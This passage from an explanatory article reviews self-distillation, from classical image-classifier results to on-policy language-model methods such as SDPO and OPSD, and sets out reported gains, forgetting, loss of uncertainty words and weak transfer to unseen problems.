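The comparison with SAM on CIFAR-10 is also hard to reconcile with the flatness explanation. With ordinary augmentation, self-distilled students were flatter than networks trained with SAM but less accurate. The best ResNet-18 student reached 95.84%, compared with 96.25% for the SAM network, and the best VGG-16 student reached 94.50%, compared with 95.02%. Strong augmentation made the teachers both sharper and more accurate, and Mason-Williams and colleagues later found the same using other measures of sharpness.

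Such comparisons are harder to interpret when networks differ in how closely they fit their labels. In *DOT*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023) plotted the loss surfaces of students distilled from larger teachers. The students' minima looked flatter than those of networks trained on labels alone, but their training loss on the true labels was higher. If the same is true of self-distilled students, they differ from their teachers in how well they fit the training data as well as in flatness. A student could then do better on new images because its soft targets kept it from fitting every label closely, with the flatter surface as a side effect.

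## Self-distillation in language models

In research on language models, "self-distillation" now usually means training a single model as both teacher and student. Unlike in the classical version, where both receive the same inputs, the teacher's prompt also contains help such as a worked solution or an error message. Researchers call this help privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal that exists during training but not at test time. The aim is to train the model to do without help what it can already do with it.

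The student also starts from the teacher's weights instead of random ones. It trains on answers it has just written, which makes the procedure on-policy.

### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Given only this prompt, the student writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model, acting as the teacher, processes the student's answer with the feedback in its prompt and computes the probability of each possible next token at every position. This takes little extra time because the teacher doesn't write a new answer. A gradient step then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which stay fixed.

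If x is the prompt, z the privileged information and y the student's answer, of length T, a common form of the loss is

(1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | x, z, y before t) ‖ p(· | x, y before t) ).

For example, suppose after `n` the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to "+ 1" and 0.1 to a closing bracket, while the teacher assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The gradient with respect to each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.7 for "+ 1" and −0.7 for the bracket. The step therefore lowers the score for "+ 1" and raises the score for the bracket. The gradient is zero where the two sets of probabilities agree.

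Reinforcement learning gives much coarser feedback. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the usual method for comparison, samples several answers to a problem and checks whether each is correct. Every token in an answer gets the same credit: the answer's reward minus the group's average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight are correct, each token in a correct answer gets 0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight answers are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

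### Reported gains over reinforcement learning

Hübotter and colleagues call their method SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation). Its teacher receives error messages and, if the student has solved the problem in another attempt, that solution. They tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 131 programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, which SDPO matched with a quarter as many generated answers.

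On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. The averages cover ten combinations of model and task, and about two-thirds of SDPO's lead comes from one of them, Olmo3-7B on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher receives a worked solution to a mathematics problem. Qwen3 models have a "thinking mode", in which they write out long reasoning before answering. During training, OPSD turns this mode on for the teacher and off for the student. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, measured with thinking mode on.

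| Model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO only with the smallest model. With the two larger models, its lead was about one point and depended on choosing the best checkpoint. However, OPSD used far less computation, because it sampled one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight answers of up to about 16,000 tokens each.

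### Learning one task after another

Self-distillation might also help a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's answer to each question. They trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn, and it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers, the model lost earlier skills as soon as training moved to the next task.

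They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the figures were 98% and 80%. The method depends on how well a model can learn from an example in its prompt. On the science task, the method scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion.

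Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results for SDPO when they compared it with GRPO. They trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. After the mathematics stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of all four stages, SDPO's AIME score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

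These findings are compatible, because self-distillation could cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed answers but more than reinforcement learning. The two groups also used different methods and tasks. Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the weights more than GRPO did, and a larger change can cause more forgetting even if the curvature is the same. After the mathematics stage, averaging the new weights with the original ones raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original model's 62.9%.

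### Shorter and more confident reasoning

A teacher model that is given the solution may express little doubt, and its student may learn to write just as confidently without having the solution. In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues examined this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait" and "perhaps".

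| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. Its AIME score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when the answers had been written without help, and to 20.2% when they had been written with the full solution in view. SDPO, which trains on the student's own answers, also cut the AIME score by about 40% when the teacher had the full solution, whereas GRPO raised it slightly.

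The results also depended on the breadth of the training set. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems, SDPO did worse than the original model even after training on about 14,000 problems, and smaller training sets made the decline worse. Short, confident answers therefore helped on a narrow set of familiar problems but not on new ones.

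To test whether losing the uncertainty words causes the decline, they penalised those words during GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, but the penalty also covered "check" and "alternatively", so the model may also have done less checking and tried fewer approaches.

Later results suggest that the missing words are only part of the explanation. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that privileged teachers discouraged words of reconsideration, and that accuracy fell by up to 17% in models that reason at length. But *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found the same pressure against these words whether training improved the student or made it worse. Relaxing the loss on these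 words barely changed the student's use of them.

### Unseen problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested SDPO on the same 131 programming problems, holding back only some of the tests that check each solution. In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues corrected this in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* by dividing the problems into two equal sets, one for training and one for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

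| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO learned to solve its training problems well enough to pass new tests, but this did not help it solve other problems. It trained on only about 65 problems, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that SDPO is especially vulnerable to small training sets. But GRPO improved on new problems after training on the same set.

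Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately on biology, chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use, then tested each model on all five. On the subject used for training, accuracy averaged 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO, up from 49.6%. After training on any of the sciences, SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. After training on tool use, SDPO raised it by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

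They also measured how well each method's gradient aligned with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems. On programming, SDPO's gradient was less well aligned than GRPO's in all three models. OPSD's gradient pointed away from the reward-raising direction in every Qwen3 model, yet some of those models later improved a great deal, so alignment at the start of training is a poor guide to the final result. Self-distillation's gradients were also far less noisy than GRPO's, but lower noise does not help if the gradient points the wrong way.

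### How much the worked solution contributes

In mathematics, most of OPSD's benefit seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with teachers that had the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. The table gives average accuracy on three competitions.

| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
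|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking on | Correct | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking on | None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking on | From another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Thinking off | Correct | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Thinking off | None | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Thinking off | From another problem | 64.9% | 19.1% |

With thinking off, only the students of thinking teachers improved much, and they did best when the teacher had no solution. These students had learned to write long reasoning even with thinking off. With thinking on, every kind of teacher produced a gain of one or two points, even a non-thinking teacher with no solution, which had almost nothing to teach. Part of these small gains may come from reporting each method's best checkpoint.

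Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, investigated why the solution adds so little. They found that it helped teachers reach the right answer but did not make them good at finding the student's mistakes. On problems that the models had failed 12 times in a row, teachers with the solution were right 41% to 64% of the time, compared with at most 3% without it. When asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, the same teachers recognised only 13% to 26% of the incorrect ones.

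The solution can sometimes help. Qiu and Agarwal also tested a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. Teacher and student both used thinking mode, so only the solution could make their initial predictions differ. After 100 steps, the variant scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.3 points higher when trained with a polished solution than without one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of help tested.

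### Why this does not test the classical theory

SDPO and OPSD can speed up learning on the training tasks, but these experiments give little reason to expect better performance on unfamiliar problems. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on new facts are more encouraging. Larger models may also make better teachers, and the largest that Adhinarta and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters.

The classical theory of shrinkage makes no prediction about these methods. In ridge regression, the student differs from its teacher because the penalty shrinks the fit a second time. In on-policy self-distillation, a teacher and student with the same weights, prompt and thinking mode make identical predictions, so the loss is zero and the student does not change. All the initial training signal comes from differences in prompt or thinking mode, which the classical theory does not include.

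Self-distillation can also make a language model more confident, whereas classical soft labels discourage overconfidence. A teacher with the solution in its prompt is often more confident than its student, and training passes on that confidence. SDPO's failures on new problems therefore do not test the shrinkage explanation, and successes would not have either. A direct test would give teacher and student the same inputs and train both from the same starting weights with the same regularisation, so that only their training targets differed.
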